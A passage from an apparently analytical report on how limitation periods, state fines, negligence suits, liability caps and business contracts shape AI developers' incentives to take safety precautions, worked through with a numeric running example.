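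| Injury in January 2038, obvious at once | No | Apparently not |

The last two rows show that the cause of the lag matters. The 25-year period helps someone whose injury developed unnoticed, but it doesn't seem to help someone whom an old model first injures after eleven years. The same problem would arise if a published model sat unused for a decade before somebody misused it.

In the running example, harm comes to light after exactly five years, so without an earlier investigation the Commission would have to impose its fine that same day. If the lag is six years, the fine for a one-off infringement is zero, whether the maximum fine is 600 or 600,000. If the Commission had opened an investigation in year four, it could still impose the fine in year six. A 5% chance of paying 600 then would be equivalent to a cost of about 12 for the developer at the start, enough to motivate the precautions.

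The cut-off does less damage when flaws surface gradually. Suppose a careless developer has a 5% chance of a flaw, flaws surface after ten years on average, and the Commission fines the developer 600 as soon as one surfaces. Without a cut-off, the expected fine has a present value of 12. A ten-year cut-off reduces it to 11 and a five-year cut-off to 8.6. The developer already discounts late fines heavily, so removing them matters less than the number of excluded cases suggests. In this example, the five-year cut-off still lowers the expected fine enough that the developer skips the precautions.

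Developers may also discard evidence before harm comes to light. California and New York require developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the full versions for five years, so the originals may be gone if a victim discovers harm in year six. Illinois's bill required developers to keep each full audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, which suits late harm much better.

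### Negligence suits in the United States

The small state fines leave victims free to sue a developer for negligence. New York's act creates no new right for victims to sue, but its duties add to those in other laws, and the same is true in California.

American courts can demand more care than an industry usually takes. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a court held that a tugboat should have had a working radio receiver, although boats commonly went without one. The court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo. In the running example, the same comparison would favour the precautions even if every rival skipped them.

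Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary safety standards can carry legal weight because a court can use them to decide what was reasonable. The frameworks that state laws require could serve the same purpose. A plaintiff could point to a precaution that the developer publicly promised but did not take, and the damages could be hundreds of times the state fine. It is hard to judge how much this adds to deterrence, since the plaintiff must still show that the omission caused the harm and the developer must still be able to pay.

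Kierans and colleagues also discuss the American law that caps liability for nuclear accidents at the insurance available to the industry. They suggest that such a cap can encourage companies to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily, but acknowledge that it does not limit the size of an accident. In the running example, a cap of 400 on the AI developer's liability would preserve its incentive to take precautions if it pays at once, but not if it pays in year five, when the stake has to be 706.

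### Contracts between businesses

Business customers can try to negotiate contracts that give them the protection the directive doesn't. Suppose the harm of 1,000 would fall equally on 100 business customers, each of which pays the developer 0.5 a year. If the contracts cap the developer's liability at one year's fees, it owes at most 50 in total. Precautions then reduce its expected damages by only 1.5, which is less than they cost, so it skips them. The cap would have to equal nearly seven years of fees to make precautions worthwhile for the developer, or about 14 years of fees with a five-year lag.

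A single customer can't fix this by negotiating better terms. If one customer gets full cover for its loss of 10, the developer's total liability rises only from 50 to 59.5. That customer receives more compensation after a disaster, but the system is no safer. About 30 of the 100 customers would need full cover before the developer took the precautions, and the other 70 would benefit without paying for full cover themselves. Each customer therefore has a reason to leave the negotiating to others.

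Other terms can have similar effects. An indemnity is a promise to pay claims that outsiders bring against the customer, and it encourages only the precautions that prevent those claims. A promise to cover copyright disputes, for example, gives the developer no reason to stop its agents from deleting files. A warranty that expires after one year works like a one-year cut-off date. If the flaw surfaces in year five, the developer owes nothing under the warranty, so the warranty has no effect on the developer's effort.

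The directive prevents such terms from reducing an injured person's claim, but companies can still divide the cost among themselves. If a defective AI component makes a larger product dangerous, victims can demand full compensation from the manufacturer of either the component or the product. The one that pays may normally seek a contribution from the other, but the product's manufacturer can give up that right by contract if the component comes from a small software company. Victims can still sue the software company, but it pays nothing if they sue the richer manufacturer instead. The manufacturer then has to check the component itself or find another way to motivate its supplier.

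If the liable companies are insolvent or have closed by the time harm emerges, the directive lets member states compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably one that taxpayers don't fund. Such a scheme helps victims but doesn't make developers more careful. Neither the directive nor California's act requires a developer to carry insurance, post a bond or defer its managers' pay.
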